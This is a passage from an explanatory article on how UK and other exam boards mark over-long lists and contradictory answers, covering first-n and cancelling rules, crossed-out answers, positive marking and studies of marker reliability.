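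Under the first-n rule, a candidate has no reason to add or withhold a third or later metal, apart from the time it takes to write. The cancelling rule gives a strong reason to stop, because as long as the score is above zero, each extra answer lowers the expected score by the probability that it is wrong. A candidate who is 95% sure of a third metal loses 0.05 marks on average by including it. Unlike formula scoring, the cancelling rule has no break-even probability above which an extra answer is worth giving.

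The cancelling rule can hurt students who know a lot. If a student writes "iron, steel, nickel, cobalt, tin", AQA's rule about errors leaves at most 1 mark under the n − w formula, while a student who can name only iron and steel gets 2. A first-n rule gives both students 2. The first student could have had full marks by stopping after two metals, so students lose marks this way when they don't know the rule or misread the question. It is therefore important for boards to publicise a cancelling rule. AQA's *Exploring common misunderstandings in GCSE science* (2023), a booklet for teachers to use with their students, explains how surplus answers lose marks and advises students to give only as many answers as the question asks for.

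### Cases that are hard to mark

**Errors within the limit.** In the Irish protein example, calcium loses the candidate 3 marks as the fifth answer but none as the fourth. Both lists still end up 3 marks short of the maximum, because a candidate who puts calcium fourth has already missed the marks for nitrogen.

Oddly, the rule still gives 9 marks both to someone who knows all four elements and adds calcium and to someone who knows only three and guesses calcium. The first candidate would have got 12 marks without the addition, whereas the second lost nothing by guessing.

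**Neutral responses.** Both AQA and Cambridge tell examiners to disregard certain extra answers, so "nail, iron, steel" should score 2 under either board's rule if "nail" is neutral. Without this exception, a first-n rule would give only 1, because "nail" would take one of the two places. Neutral answers can't earn marks, so they don't help candidates hedge, but the examiners' decision about which answers are neutral can change a candidate's score by a mark.

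Students can't always predict that decision. In the 2022 AQA biology paper, one question gives 2 marks for non-living factors such as water and temperature, and a student who adds "carbon dioxide" to a correct answer loses nothing because examiners ignore it. Another question gives 2 marks for noticing that a person's glucose and insulin are higher than average. There, AQA lists "higher cholesterol" under "do not accept", its label for an answer so wrong that it loses the mark even if the student also gives the right answer.

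**Numbered lines.** Many papers print one numbered line for each answer. AQA's science examiners still mark the response as a whole, and Cambridge's read it as continuous prose. OCR's examiners finish each line before moving to the next. AQA's psychology rule for boxes works differently, because it takes the first answer from each box. The table shows what happens if a candidate is asked for two magnetic materials and squeezes two answers onto the first of two lines:

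| How the examiner reads the lines | Line 1: iron, tin. Line 2: steel | Line 1: iron, steel. Line 2: tin |
|---|---|---|
| As a whole, with errors cancelling | 1 | 1 |
| First two answers in reading order | 1 | 2 |
| First answer on each line | 2 | 1 |

Under OCR's rule, a candidate who writes "iron, tin" on the first of two numbered lines and "steel" on the second gets nothing for steel, because iron and tin already count as the two answers. Candidates might reasonably assume instead that each line is marked separately.

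AQA's wording doesn't make clear how to mark a list that contains a wrong answer and more right answers than there are marks. Suppose a student answers a 2-mark question with "iron, steel, nickel, tin", where only tin is wrong. If tin cancels one of the three right answers, two remain, and the student gets 2 marks. If the examiner first caps the credit at 2 marks and then takes one off for tin, the student gets 1.

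AQA's statement about when a student scores zero supports the stricter reading. The answer "iron, steel, nickel, cobalt, tin, copper" has two errors and 2 marks are available, so it scores zero. The more lenient reading would subtract the two errors from the four right answers and give 2. It would also restore some of the incentive to write long lists. A student who had written "iron, tin" could raise the score from 1 to 2 by adding both steel and nickel, although adding only one of them would make no difference.

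Another problem arises on questions worth more marks, because AQA says that each error cancels a right answer and doesn't limit this to surplus errors. If this is applied literally to the list "carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, calcium, aluminium", the two errors cancel two of the three right answers, leaving credit for one element, compared with two under the Irish rule.

The literal reading can penalise a student for adding a right answer. Suppose a question asks for four elements and a student writes "carbon, hydrogen, calcium, aluminium". The list is not too long, so the student gets credit for the two right answers. If the student adds oxygen, the list is too long, and the two wrong answers cancel two of the three right ones, leaving credit for only one. AQA probably does not intend this, but its worked examples do not rule it out, because they are worth only 1 or 2 marks and both readings give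 the same score on them.

**Crossed-out answers.** Candidates can usually avoid a cancelling rule by crossing out the surplus answer. Irish examiners give the full 4 marks to a candidate who writes "lignin, chitin" and crosses out chitin. If a candidate writes only "lignin" and crosses it out, the examiners ignore the deletion and still give 4 marks. WJEC is stricter. It does not mark a crossed-out answer, even if the candidate has written nothing in its place, unless the candidate states that the deletion was a mistake. In its example, a candidate correctly names Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain as Britain's wartime prime ministers, crosses one out, and gets 1 mark instead of 2.

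Allowing deletions fits the purpose of a list rule, because a candidate who crosses out an answer has chosen between the alternatives instead of hedging.

### Tick boxes and linking lines

A question that asks candidates to tick three boxes is a list question with the possible answers already printed. This makes a shotgun answer especially easy, because the candidate doesn't have to think of anything to write. The examiner also can't apply a first-n rule, because there is no way to tell from four ticks on paper which three came first.

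AQA and WJEC cancel marks when a candidate ticks too many answers. If a question asks for two ticks and a student gives three, AQA allows at most 1 mark, even if two of the ticks are right. In WJEC's example, three of nine statements are correct, and a candidate who ticks those three and one wrong one gets 3 − 1 = 2. WJEC applies this rule to paper exams. On a computer, the software can block a fourth tick.

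Questions that ask candidates to join boxes with lines work like a set of one-answer lists. AQA tells students that any extra line from a box cancels a correct one, because the examiner won't know which line the student means. Pearson, another exam board, does the same. In an example from its *GCSE Biology 1BI0 1F* (2024), a candidate who drew more than one line from each of the body's defences to its possible functions scored nothing.

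If n of the K options are right, a candidate who ticks every box gets n − (K − n) = 2n − K marks under WJEC's rule, or zero if this is negative. In the example with nine statements, this is 6 − 9 = −3, so the candidate gets zero. But the rule works less well when most of the options are right. If a question asks for four ticks and has five options, a candidate who ticks all five gets 3 marks out of 4 without knowing anything. To prevent this, the question writer needs to make at least half the options wrong.

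George Miller's 1925 rule, described earlier, used the smallest deduction that would give zero to a candidate who ticked everything. For WJEC's nine statements, that would be half a mark for each extra tick, so that six extra ticks cancel the three marks. WJEC takes off a whole mark, which affects candidates with partial knowledge. Suppose a candidate is sure of two correct statements and cannot decide between two others for the third. Choosing one of them gives 2.5 marks on average. Ticking both gives 2.5 marks for certain under Miller's rule but only 2 under WJEC's, so a WJEC candidate does better to choose. Miller's rule would let the candidate admit the doubt without losing marks on average, much as the adapted form of elimination testing does.

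WJEC never gives less than zero for a question, so errors in one list don't reduce the marks a candidate earns elsewhere on the paper, as they would under formula scoring. Once a candidate's score on a question is zero, further wrong answers can't lower it. Under a cancelling rule this doesn't encourage long lists, because extra answers can't raise the score either.

The floor of zero has more effect in plus/minus scoring, which test makers use for questions that tell candidates to select all the options that apply without saying how many do. A candidate gains a point for each right option selected and loses a point for each wrong one, but cannot score below zero on the question. The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States and Canada, has used this scoring for select-all questions since a redesign in 2023. Before that, candidates had to select exactly the right options to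 score anything.

Plus/minus scoring is right-minus-wrong scoring applied to the options within an item. Without the floor of zero, an option would be worth selecting only if its chance of being right were above one half. With the floor, the first selection carries no risk, because a candidate who has selected nothing has no points to lose. If two of six options are right, a candidate who selects one at random gains a third of a point on average, but would lose a third of a point without the floor. Selecting more options at random scores less than selecting one. Two random selections score 0.13 points on average, three score 0.2, and all six score zero.

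For candidates who already have some points, plus/minus scoring discourages guesses that a list rule allows. Suppose three of six options are right, and a candidate is sure of two but has no idea which of the other four is the third. If the question asks for three ticks and WJEC's rule applies, guessing the third raises the candidate's average score from 2 to 2.25. Under plus/minus scoring, the same guess lowers it from 2 to 1.5. Plus/minus scoring also puts cautious candidates at a disadvantage, as other guessing penalties do.

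### Why extra essays are treated differently

OCR uses its first-n rule because it assumes that a candidate who gives too many short answers is trying to "hedge their bets" and would get "undue benefit" if examiners marked them all. It expects candidates to pick the most relevant or correct answers instead.

OCR does the opposite when a candidate answers too many optional essay questions. Examiners mark all the essays and count the best ones. OCR assumes that these candidates have already penalised themselves by spending time on essays they didn't need to write. The two rules are consistent because writing a third essay takes time away from the other two, whereas writing a third metal takes only a few seconds.

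Other boards also let the best attempt count. If a candidate answers both of two alternative questions, WJEC awards the higher mark. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *0547/42 Cambridge IGCSE* (2024) applies the same rule to optional questions. In Scotland, under SQA's *N5 Biology* (2022), examiners mark both graphs if a candidate draws two, and give the higher score.

Counting the best attempt rewards extra attempts. Suppose a candidate's essay is equally likely to earn 10 or 14 marks, depending on how well the topic suits them. One essay earns 12 on average. If the candidate writes two essays of the same standard and the better one counts, they get 14 three times out of four, for an average of 13. The strategy fails only if writing the extra essay lowers the standard of the others enough to lose more than the one mark gained. That is likely when time is short, but less likely for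 a fast writer or in an exam that leaves time to spare. It is also less likely with an extra graph, which takes much less time than an essay.

If a candidate gives two versions of an answer and crosses out neither, Irish examiners mark both and accept the one with more marks, but they may not combine points from the two. A candidate who has half the points in one version and half in the other therefore gets half marks. This removes the advantage of spreading points across several attempts, though candidates still benefit from having a second try.

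OCR's assumption about hedging will sometimes be wrong, since a candidate who names four magnetic materials may know all four. Under OCR's rule, that candidate loses nothing if the first two answers are right, but under a cancelling rule they could lose a mark for an error in the fourth. A board that can't tell hedging from enthusiasm therefore has good reason to prefer a first-n rule wherever the answers have a clear order.

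## Contradiction rules and the principle of positive marking

List rules depend on counting answers, which is hard when a question asks for an explanation. Suppose a candidate has to explain how the body cools itself but can't remember whether blood vessels near the skin widen (the correct answer) or narrow. The candidate can write "widen" in the first sentence and "narrow" in the third, and an examiner who looks only for correct points will give the mark. Under a contradiction rule, a correct statement earns no credit if the same response contradicts it.

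### Forms of the rule

OCR's *Biology A H020/01 Mark Scheme for June 2022* (2022), for an exam at AS level (a step below A-level), gives no mark for contradictory responses, even if one of them is correct. Likewise, OCR gives no mark to a candidate who chooses two options in a multiple-choice question with one right answer, because the examiner can't tell which one came first.

Cambridge University Press & Assessment puts the rule as a limit on the examiner, who should not choose between contradictory statements in the same part of a question. Wrong science that has nothing to do with the question does no harm. When a question asks for a set number of answers, Cambridge combines this with the first-n rule described earlier. Examiners check the whole response for conflicts and treat two conflicting answers as one incorrect answer. If a question asks for two ways in which the body cools itself,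 the marks should be:

| Candidate's answer | Marks out of 2 |
|---|---|
| vessels widen, sweating, shivering | 2 |
| vessels widen, sweating, vessels narrow | 1 |
| vessels widen, vessels narrow, sweating | 1 |

Shivering warms the body, but the examiner can ignore it because it comes after the two answers that count and contradicts neither. "Vessels narrow" contradicts the first answer wherever it appears in the list. In the last row, the conflicting pair takes up only one of the two places, leaving the other for sweating. If Cambridge counted the pair as two answers, sweating would come third and earn nothing.

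A board can also list wrong answers that block a mark. AQA labels them "do not accept" or "do not allow", and Cambridge marks them R, for "reject". In Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers*, NOT means that a wrong answer cancels a right one, and IGNORE means that examiners can disregard the wrong answer. Similar labels don't always mean the same thing. OCR defines "do not allow" as covering answers that are not worthy of credit, but the definition doesn't specify whether such an answer also cancels a correct one beside it.

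AQA's rule for longer answers is much milder. In levels-based marking for GCSE biology, AQA tells examiners to ignore irrelevant points but to withhold full marks if an incorrect statement contradicts a correct one. On a 6-mark question, this rules out only the sixth mark, though the contradiction may also lower the examiner's opinion of the whole answer.

### Contradictions, errors and repetitions

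Suppose a candidate earns a mark for "Blood vessels near the skin widen" and then adds another sentence. What happens to the mark usually depends on how the new sentence relates to the first:

| Added sentence | What it is | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| "They get narrower." | Contradiction | The candidate loses the mark |
| "The liver makes insulin." | Unrelated error (the pancreas makes it) | None |
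| "Normal body temperature is about 37°C." | Neutral response | None |
| "The vessels get wider." | Repetition | No second mark |

The College Board applies the same rule to a question in its 2025 AP psychology exam. Students lose nothing for incorrect information unless it directly contradicts correct information that would have earned a point in the same part of the question.

Two answers can conflict without being logical opposites. An example in SQA's *2025 Chemistry Advanced Higher Question Paper Finalised Marking Instructions* (2025) asks for the colour that appears when blue Fehling's solution is warmed with an aldehyde. The right answer is red, and "red green" gets no marks. Green contradicts red because the question asks for one colour. But adding copper to a list of magnetic metals doesn't contradict the answer iron. Examiners have to consider the question as well as the answer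 when they decide whether two statements conflict.

SQA's chemistry examiners ignore additions that don't conflict with the correct answer, even if the additions are false. If a question asks why copper is the wrong material for a tube, "Copper has a low melting point and is coloured grey" keeps its mark, although copper isn't grey. The rule in SQA's *2025 Biology Higher Paper 2 Question Paper Finalised Marking Instructions* (2025) is broader, because either contradictory information or "an extra, incorrect, response" can negate a correct response. Read literally, this allows a biology examiner to cancel a mark for an error that a chemistry examiner would ignore.

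Scottish biology examiners have had more detailed guidance in the past. The *2003 Biology Intermediate 1 Finalised Marking Instructions* (2003) listed unacceptable answers in two columns, one for those that negate a correct answer and one for those that don't. Where the correct answer was that the heart pumps blood, "carry blood" earned no mark but didn't negate the correct answer, while any addition about breathing did. Examiners still had no fixed rule and had to use their professional judgement.

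An answer that only repeats the question also earns nothing without being wrong. *Science KS2 2009 Mark Schemes* (2009), for tests at the end of primary school in England, distinguishes answers that rephrase the question from answers that imply incorrect science. It also allows for answers that are insufficient but not incorrect, which earn no credit alone but don't lose pupils credit when added to a correct response.

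### Accept, Ignore and Reject

One question in AQA's June 2025 A-level biology paper uses all three labels for a single mark. It concerns methylation, in which small chemical groups attach to DNA, and its effect on a gene called CDH1. One correct answer is that methylation reduces or prevents transcription, the copying of the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA). Examiners accept an answer about making less mRNA, ignore "switching off", and reject the claim that methylation causes mutation. Some possible answers would score as follows:

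| Student's answer | Mark |
|---|---|
| It prevents transcription of the gene | 1 |
| The cell makes less mRNA | 1 |
| It switches the gene off | 0 |
| It switches the gene off, so the cell makes less mRNA | 1 |
| It causes a mutation, so the cell makes less mRNA | 0 |

"Switches the gene off" isn't enough for the mark, but the student can still earn it by saying more. Once a student has claimed that methylation causes mutation, nothing else they write can earn the mark. This assumes that "reject" means the same as "do not allow", because AQA's instructions define "do not allow" but not "reject", the term used in its comments on the questions.

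The last answer in the table doesn't contradict itself, because a mutation could also reduce the amount of mRNA. AQA presumably rejects it because the student has confused methylation with a change in the DNA sequence. A list of rejected answers can therefore catch misunderstandings that a contradiction rule would miss, but only if examiners have thought of them. AQA's senior examiners add to the scheme after looking at students' scripts, and other examiners refer unusual answers to the lead examiner.

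A student who gives a rejected answer usually loses one mark rather than all the marks for the question. On a 3-mark question about how bacteria divide, AQA rejects any mention of mitosis, but only for the mark about copying the circular DNA, so a student who mentions it can still earn the other two marks. On a 2-mark question in SQA's chemistry paper about why a compound is coloured, a candidate who says that the compound emits light can't earn the first mark, which is for saying which colour it absorbs, but can still earn the second for explaining how its electrons move.

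Small differences in wording can determine which label applies. In a question about a modified form of insulin in OCR's 2022 paper, candidates can earn the mark by saying that the insulin is harder for enzymes to break down. OCR ignores "takes longer" and does not allow the claim that enzymes can't break it down at all. A student would have trouble predicting all three decisions.

### Why a contradictory answer earns nothing

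The argument for a contradiction rule is that a candidate who writes both that blood vessels widen and that they narrow hasn't shown that they know which is true. To give the mark, the examiner would have to pick out the right statement, which is the candidate's job. The rule is also fair, on this argument, because the candidate could have crossed out one of the statements.

The rule also gives candidates a reason to choose one answer. Suppose a candidate thinks that "widen" is 60% likely to be right and "narrow" 40%. Writing only "widen" earns 0.6 marks on average. Writing both earns a full mark under hits-only marking but nothing under a contradiction rule. A wrong single guess loses no marks, so caution should affect scores much less than under a guessing penalty.

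But the rule gives no credit for admitting doubt. A candidate who is evenly torn between two answers and writes both scores zero, but would score half a mark on average by picking one at random. This is reasonable when only two answers are possible, because naming both shows no knowledge. With five possible colours, though, "red or green" could correctly rule out three. The adapted form of elimination testing described earlier would give 0.38 of a mark for this, whereas a contradiction rule gives nothing.

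As with list rules, the boards' instructions give no figures on whether candidates respond to these incentives.

### Corrections and crossed-out answers

A candidate who writes "Blood vessels narrow. No, they widen" has made two conflicting statements but has chosen between them, so the examiner doesn't have to. SQA's Advanced Higher chemistry rule would still refuse the mark for a correction like this, because it applies whenever a right answer and a wrong answer are both present.

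For National 5 chemistry, a lower-level exam, SQA (2025) cancels the mark when a correct answer is "followed by" a wrong one. Taken literally, this rule lets a candidate correct a mistake and still get the mark. But if the correct answer is red, it would also give the mark to "green, red" and refuse it to "red, green", although neither candidate has chosen between the two. The order of two answers is weak evidence of a correction unless the candidate also writes something like "no" or "I mean".

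OCR's rule for longer answers can leave a correction unmarked. If a question asks for one developed response and a candidate writes two without crossing out the first, examiners mark only the first. They have to judge whether the second passage is a new start or a badly expressed continuation. A candidate who realises halfway through that their explanation is wrong should therefore cross it out as well as write a better one.

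In some tests, credit depends on where answers appear on the page. Under the *Key stage 1 mathematics test mark schemes* (2026), for children of about seven in England, a wrong answer in the answer box takes precedence over a right one in the working. The *Key stage 2 English grammar, punctuation and spelling test mark schemes* (2025) allow pupils aged about eleven credit for a correct answer outside the answer space, but only if no answer elsewhere contradicts it. Under the *2015 key stage 2 level 6 mathematics tests mark schemes* (2015), pupils who kept working after reaching the right answer lost the mark only if the extra working contradicted what they had already done.

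Crossing out is the clearest way to withdraw an answer. OCR doesn't mark a crossed-out response if the candidate has provided a clear alternative. Practice varies when the candidate has written nothing in its place:

| Instructions to examiners | Crossed-out answer with no replacement |
|---|---|
| OCR, AS-level biology, 2022 | Examiners may mark it if they can read it |
| WJEC, A-level physics, 2020 | Examiners should mark it |
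| England, key stage 2 level 6 mathematics, 2015 | Markers mark it if they can read it |
| England, key stage 2 mathematics, 2026 | No marks |
| England, key stage 1 mathematics, 2026 | No marks |

The physics instruction in WJEC's *GCE A Level Physics Component 1 Newtonian Physics Autumn 2020 Mark Scheme* (2020) is more lenient than the general WJEC guidance described earlier. The rule for eleven-year-olds in *Key stage 2 mathematics test mark schemes* (2026) also covers answers that pupils have erased.

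The stricter policy fits the argument for contradiction rules better, because if crossing out withdraws a statement, it should do so whether or not the candidate writes a replacement. The lenient policy is kinder to a candidate who crosses out a right answer, and it doesn't help anyone hedge, because the examiner never credits both a crossed-out answer and its replacement.

### Answers that only look contradictory

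The answer "Either they widen or they narrow" is true, so it can't be a contradiction. It gets no marks because the candidate hasn't answered the question, and the examiner would have to choose for them. If both alternatives were acceptable, the examiner wouldn't have to choose. In the mathematics tests for seven-year-olds, a child who gives several answers normally gets the mark if all of them are right.

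A conditional answer can show more knowledge than a plain one. "They widen when the body is hot and narrow when it is cold" is correct, but an examiner looking only for the words "widen" and "narrow" might see a conflict. In its 2025 A-level mark scheme, AQA makes an exception for a qualified answer of this kind. Students earn one mark for explaining that bacteria die because their processes have less ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to cells. AQA rejects "less ATP for respiration", because respiration produces ATP, but accepts it if the student specifies a step that uses ATP, such as converting glucose to glucose phosphate.

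Conditional answers can also be hedges. A candidate who writes "If the vessels widen, the body loses more heat, and if they narrow, it loses less" has not said which happens when the body is hot. The examiner has to check whether the candidate states which condition applies.

Some questions require points on both sides for full marks. AQA's 2025 paper has a 5-mark question about a study of milk protein and kidney damage in rats. The mark scheme lists two reasons for accepting the conclusion and five for doubting it, but students can earn at most 4 marks for reasons to doubt it, so they need at least one reason from each side to get full marks. A 4-mark question about treating a lung disease likewise allows at most 3 marks for reasons on one side. Students can earn one mark for saying, in favour of the drugs, that they slow the formation of scar tissue, and another for saying, against the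 drugs, that they only reduce it.

These points don't contradict each other, because there can be good reasons both for and against the same conclusion. A student who concluded both "yes" and "no" would contradict themselves, but AQA gives no mark for the conclusion on the rat question, so there would be no mark to cancel. Questions like this allow shotgun answers. The lung disease question lists eight points for 4 marks, and a student can earn the marks without deciding which side is stronger.

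SQA's *2024 Modern Studies Advanced Higher Question Paper Finalised Marking Instructions* (2024) allocates 8 marks in each 30-mark essay to combining information into a line of argument. A candidate must reach an overall conclusion to score 3 or more of these 8 marks, and must also respond to at least one counter-argument to score 5 or more.

A slip in a good explanation is the most difficult case for a strict contradiction rule. Suppose a candidate explains over several sentences how wider vessels carry more blood near the skin and so release more heat, but writes "narrower" once by mistake. Most of the answer shows that the candidate knows the process. If the rule is applied literally, the candidate still doesn't get the mark, just like someone who didn't know which word was right and wrote both.

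Boards do allow for some slips. On a GCSE question about a toxic substance moving into the blood, AQA tells examiners to ignore an incorrect name for the organ. In AQA's 25-mark A-level essays, the top band (21 to 25 marks) requires no significant errors, but the band below allows "perhaps one". AQA says a significant error usually involves more than one word, so writing "narrower" once probably wouldn't count. A longer answer gives the examiner more evidence to tell a slip from a hedge, which is a good reason to reserve the strictest rule for answers of a word or two.

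### Positive marking

Contradiction rules seem to conflict with positive marking, the principle that candidates gain marks for what they show and lose none for errors or omissions. SQA and Cambridge both adopt this principle and have contradiction rules. SQA's instructions for Higher biology include the principle and a contradiction rule on the same page.

A supporter of positive marking can object that "red" scores 1 and "red green" scores 0, so the candidate loses a mark by adding an error. Calling this a cancellation rather than a deduction does not change the score. Under the rule, a candidate with some knowledge and a false belief also scores the same as one who knows nothing. And if students learn that an extra sentence can lose them a mark, they may write less and show examiners less of what they know.

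The boards reply that the candidate never earned the mark. Cambridge awards marks when candidates "clearly demonstrate" what they know, and "red green" doesn't clearly demonstrate knowledge that the colour is red. On this view, the examiner judges the answer as a whole, rather than giving a mark for red and then subtracting one for green. Crediting "red green" would also be unfair to a candidate who wrote only "green", since that candidate may have known just as much but took the risk of choosing.

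This reply works only if an error cancels just the marks for the knowledge it puts in doubt. SQA's rule for the question about coloured compounds meets this condition, because a candidate who mentions emitted light loses only the mark for what the compound absorbs. Formula scoring doesn't, because a wrong answer on one question reduces the marks earned on others.

A cancelling list rule is also hard to defend in this way. If a candidate writes "iron, steel, tin", tin is wrong, but the candidate has still said that iron and steel are magnetic. Taking away a mark may be justified as a way to discourage long lists, but it is a penalty for an error. The same is true of SQA's biology rule on extra incorrect responses when the extra response doesn't conflict with the right one. Cambridge International's glossary for teachers has an abbreviation, "e.e.o.o.", for losing marks for "each error or omission",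 which positive marking rules out.

SQA's rule on units in Advanced Higher chemistry is another penalty. On most calculations, a candidate who gives the right number without a unit gets full marks, but one who adds a wrong unit loses a mark. Examiners can apply this rule only once per paper. If a wrong unit meant the candidate hadn't shown the required knowledge, examiners would have to refuse the mark every time.

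## How consistently markers apply list and contradiction rules

Two examiners can agree that half of an answer is wrong and still give it different marks. *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, by Morin, Black and colleagues, investigated such disagreements for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. The researchers gave experienced examiners scripts from three biology and four English language papers sat in 2016. For each paper, an examiner marked 50 clean scripts and reviewed another 50 that still showed the original marks. The researchers then picked out answers whose marks varied widely and asked the examiners why.

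One biology candidate gave two correct characteristics of fungal cells and two wrong ones that didn't contradict them. The mark scheme had no rule for this case. Some examiners ignored the errors and gave 2 marks, while others took off a mark and gave 1. Morin and colleagues suggest that the stricter examiners may have thought the candidate was listing every cell feature that came to mind. Another answer contradicted itself about nitrogen-fixing bacteria. One examiner thought it might be worth 6 marks if markers ignored the errors, and another thought that penalising every error could reduce it to 2.

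A clear rule would settle those disputes, but not most of the others. The researchers discussed 64 biology answers and often found more than one cause of disagreement:

| Cause of disagreement | Answers affected |
|---|---|
| Examiners were unsure what the candidate meant | 51 |
| Examiners didn't read carefully enough | 23 |
| Examiners clearly misapplied the mark scheme | 21 |
| The mark scheme left room for different views | 15 |

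To apply a contradiction rule, an examiner has to know what the candidate meant. One candidate, comparing a man with untreated diabetes to a healthy man, wrote that glycogen levels would be "a lot lower for the healthy man". Some examiners assumed the candidate had left out "than" before "for", which reverses the meaning. Different examiners gave this answer different marks, covering the full range available.

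Most of the careless readings came from "word spotting", in which an examiner sees a keyword and gives the mark without taking in the sentence. One candidate wrote that the blood, rather than the blood vessels, "vasoconstricts", and still got the mark. An examiner who marks this way could easily miss a contradiction two sentences later.

These figures don't show how common such problems are, because the scripts came from schools that had challenged their marks and the researchers chose the most disputed answers. The study suggests that a review won't reliably correct an inconsistent decision. Examiners who could see the original mark tended to keep it, and their marks varied less than those of examiners who saw a clean script.

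### How much inconsistency a rule can tolerate

A rule can discourage shotgun answers even if some examiners don't apply it. Consider again the candidate who is sure of iron and has guessed a second magnetic metal. Adding a third at random raises the average score by 0.3 marks under hits-only marking and lowers it by 0.6 under a cancelling list rule. If a share q of examiners ignore errors and the rest cancel marks, the average change is

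0.3q − 0.6(1 − q) = 0.9q − 0.6

The third metal is worth adding only if more than two-thirds of examiners ignore the rule.

Suppose examiners applying a contradiction rule overlook a conflict with probability m. A candidate who writes both "widen" and "narrow" then scores m on average, while one who writes only the likelier answer scores p, the probability that it is right. Writing both therefore scores more only if m is greater than p. With two possible answers, p is at least one half, so examiners would have to miss more than half of all conflicts. With five possible colours and a candidate who has no idea which is right, p is only 0.2. Listing all five would then score more if examiners missed the conflict more than one time in five, though a conflict between five colours is hard to miss.

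Uneven marking is still unfair to candidates who give the same answer and get different marks. It also weakens the deterrent if candidates think examiners are more lenient than they are.

### Do detailed mark schemes help?

Bramley compared examiners' marks with their team leaders' marks on 1,012 question parts from 38 exam papers taken in 2006. On half of the one-mark questions, the two agreed at least about 99% of the time. Bramley also recorded whether each mark scheme named a wrong answer that examiners should not credit.

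On questions with only one acceptable answer, agreement was lower when the mark scheme included such a warning. It was also lower on points-based questions worth 1 or 2 marks, though chance could explain that difference. On most points-based questions, agreement was about 2 or 3 percentage points higher when the scheme included qualifications or permitted variants, such as "only if" or "allow", but on questions with only one acceptable answer it was lower. Bramley suggests that the extra detail helps examiners when they are weighing up a sentence but gets in the way when they are scanning for a word.

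This is weak evidence against contradiction rules. Bramley's category covers any wrong answer named in the scheme, whether it cancels a correct answer or earns nothing. Senior examiners may also warn about wrong answers in questions that are already hard to mark, so the warnings may be a sign of disagreement rather than its cause. Once the analysis allowed for the number of marks, the type of question and the number of acceptable points, knowing whether a scheme named wrong answers did not improve its predictions.

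Examiners agreed most on single words and simple numbers and least on answers of two or more sentences. On points-based questions worth 1 or 2 marks, agreement was about 4 percentage points lower when the scheme listed more acceptable points than there were marks. Shotgun answers also have the best chance of success on questions with these longer lists. Pollitt et al. (2008), in *Improving the Quality of GCSE Assessment*, likewise found that the hardest questions to mark gave students part of the structure for an answer of anything from a phrase to several sentences. Most of the GCSE questions they looked at were of this type.

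Bramley also found that agreement on questions worth several marks was close to what would be expected if examiners decided each mark separately. Among points-based questions, agreement was 96.7% for one-mark questions and 94.4% for two-mark questions. Separate decisions would give about 93.5% for two marks (0.967²).

If the same model holds for answers in a list, some list rules should be harder to apply than others. Suppose a candidate who needs two magnetic materials correctly writes "iron, steel, nickel, cobalt", and an examiner has a 96.7% chance of judging each one correctly:

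| Rule | What the examiner has to judge correctly | Chance of giving full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Hits-only marking | Any two of the four | Over 99.9% |
| First-n list rule | The first two | 93.5% |
| Cancelling list rule | All four | 87.4% |

Real examiners would do better than this with common metals, but the order should be the same for harder lists. The calculation ignores how hard it is to separate one answer from the next under a first-n rule.

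Crossing out an answer protects a candidate from these rules but may make the script harder to mark. Tisi and colleagues (2013), in *A review of literature on marking reliability research*, describe a 2010 study by Black of five GCSE and AS exams, in which exact agreement ranged from 69.2% to 99.8%. Marking was less accurate when an answer contained crossings-out or ran outside the space provided. Examiners who mark on screen may see only the answer space, so they can miss a conflicting statement elsewhere on the page and fail to apply the contradiction rule.

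Adding detail to a mark scheme may therefore reduce the number of answers that examiners have to judge without guidance, but it gives them more to remember, according to Child, Munro and Benton (2015) in *An experimental investigation of the effects of mark scheme features on marking reliability*. They draw here on a 2011 paper by Black, Suto and Bramley, who grouped the influences on marking into features of the question, the mark scheme and the candidate's answer. One feature in their framework is whether the mark scheme specifies wrong answers.

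AlphaPlus' literature review for Ofqual, *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), found that the need for clarity was the most consistent theme in research on mark schemes. Some of the researchers it covers prefer mark schemes that state the principle behind a mark to ones that try to anticipate every answer. Their view favours a short general rule about contradictions over a long list of rejected answers, as long as examiners interpret the rule the same way.

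Exam boards can find some difficult answers before marking begins. Suto, Bramley and Black (2010), in *The interrelations of features of questions, mark schemes and examinee responses*, observed meetings at which senior examiners agreed the correct marks for 2,025 answers from five exams. The length of the discussion and the amount of disagreement both strongly predicted how closely other examiners would later agree with those marks. Answers that divide the senior examiners are therefore good tests of whether a rule about mixed answers is clear.

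### An experiment on layout

Child and colleagues ran an experiment on the layout of a mark scheme, but did not test a list or contradiction rule. They recruited 20 examiners to mark two questions from a GCSE English language paper, and paired them by their previous marking grades. One examiner in each pair would use the original levels-based scheme, and the other a version with the same level descriptions in a new layout. The new layout had key terms in bold, each set of descriptions on one page and the guidance beside them. Three examiners dropped out, leaving eight with the original scheme and nine with the new one. All 17 had four hours of training and marked the same 150 scripts.

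The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variation in marks that came from differences between candidates' answers and not between examiners:

| | Original layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, 14-mark reading question | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Reliability, 40-mark writing question | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Reliability, both questions together | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Average distance from the median total, in marks | 3.7 | 3.8 |

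Reliability improved on the writing question but not on the reading question. On the two questions together it rose slightly, even though examiners' totals were no closer. The new layout had led examiners to use a wider range of marks, so disagreements of the same size affected the ranking less. A cancelling list rule could also raise reliability by spreading scores out, without making examiners agree more closely. A study of such a rule should therefore report how far apart examiners' marks are as well as a reliability figure.

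The answers may affect marking reliability more than the mark scheme does. Pinot de Moira (2013), in *Features of a levels-based mark scheme and their effect on marking reliability*, concluded that most of the variation in reliability came from the peculiarities of individual responses.

### Who loses marks

Examiners' published comments show that these rules penalise carelessness as well as hedging. On the matching question described earlier, Pearson reported that most candidates answered correctly and only a small number lost marks by drawing too many lines. It advised candidates to follow the instructions and did not suggest that anyone was trying to gain an advantage.

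Another candidate seems more likely to have been hedging. The question asked for the shape of the lens that corrects long-sightedness, and the candidate drew both a convex and a concave lens in the box. Pearson gave no mark because one was right and the other wrong. It reported that many candidates could recall both shapes but did not always choose the correct one. Drawing both is most tempting for candidates in that position.

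A third candidate named two eye defects when the question asked for one, and both were correct. Pearson reminded candidates that a wrong extra answer could lose them the mark. These few examples were chosen for teaching, so they can't show what proportion of the candidates who lost marks were hedging.

### Marking by computer

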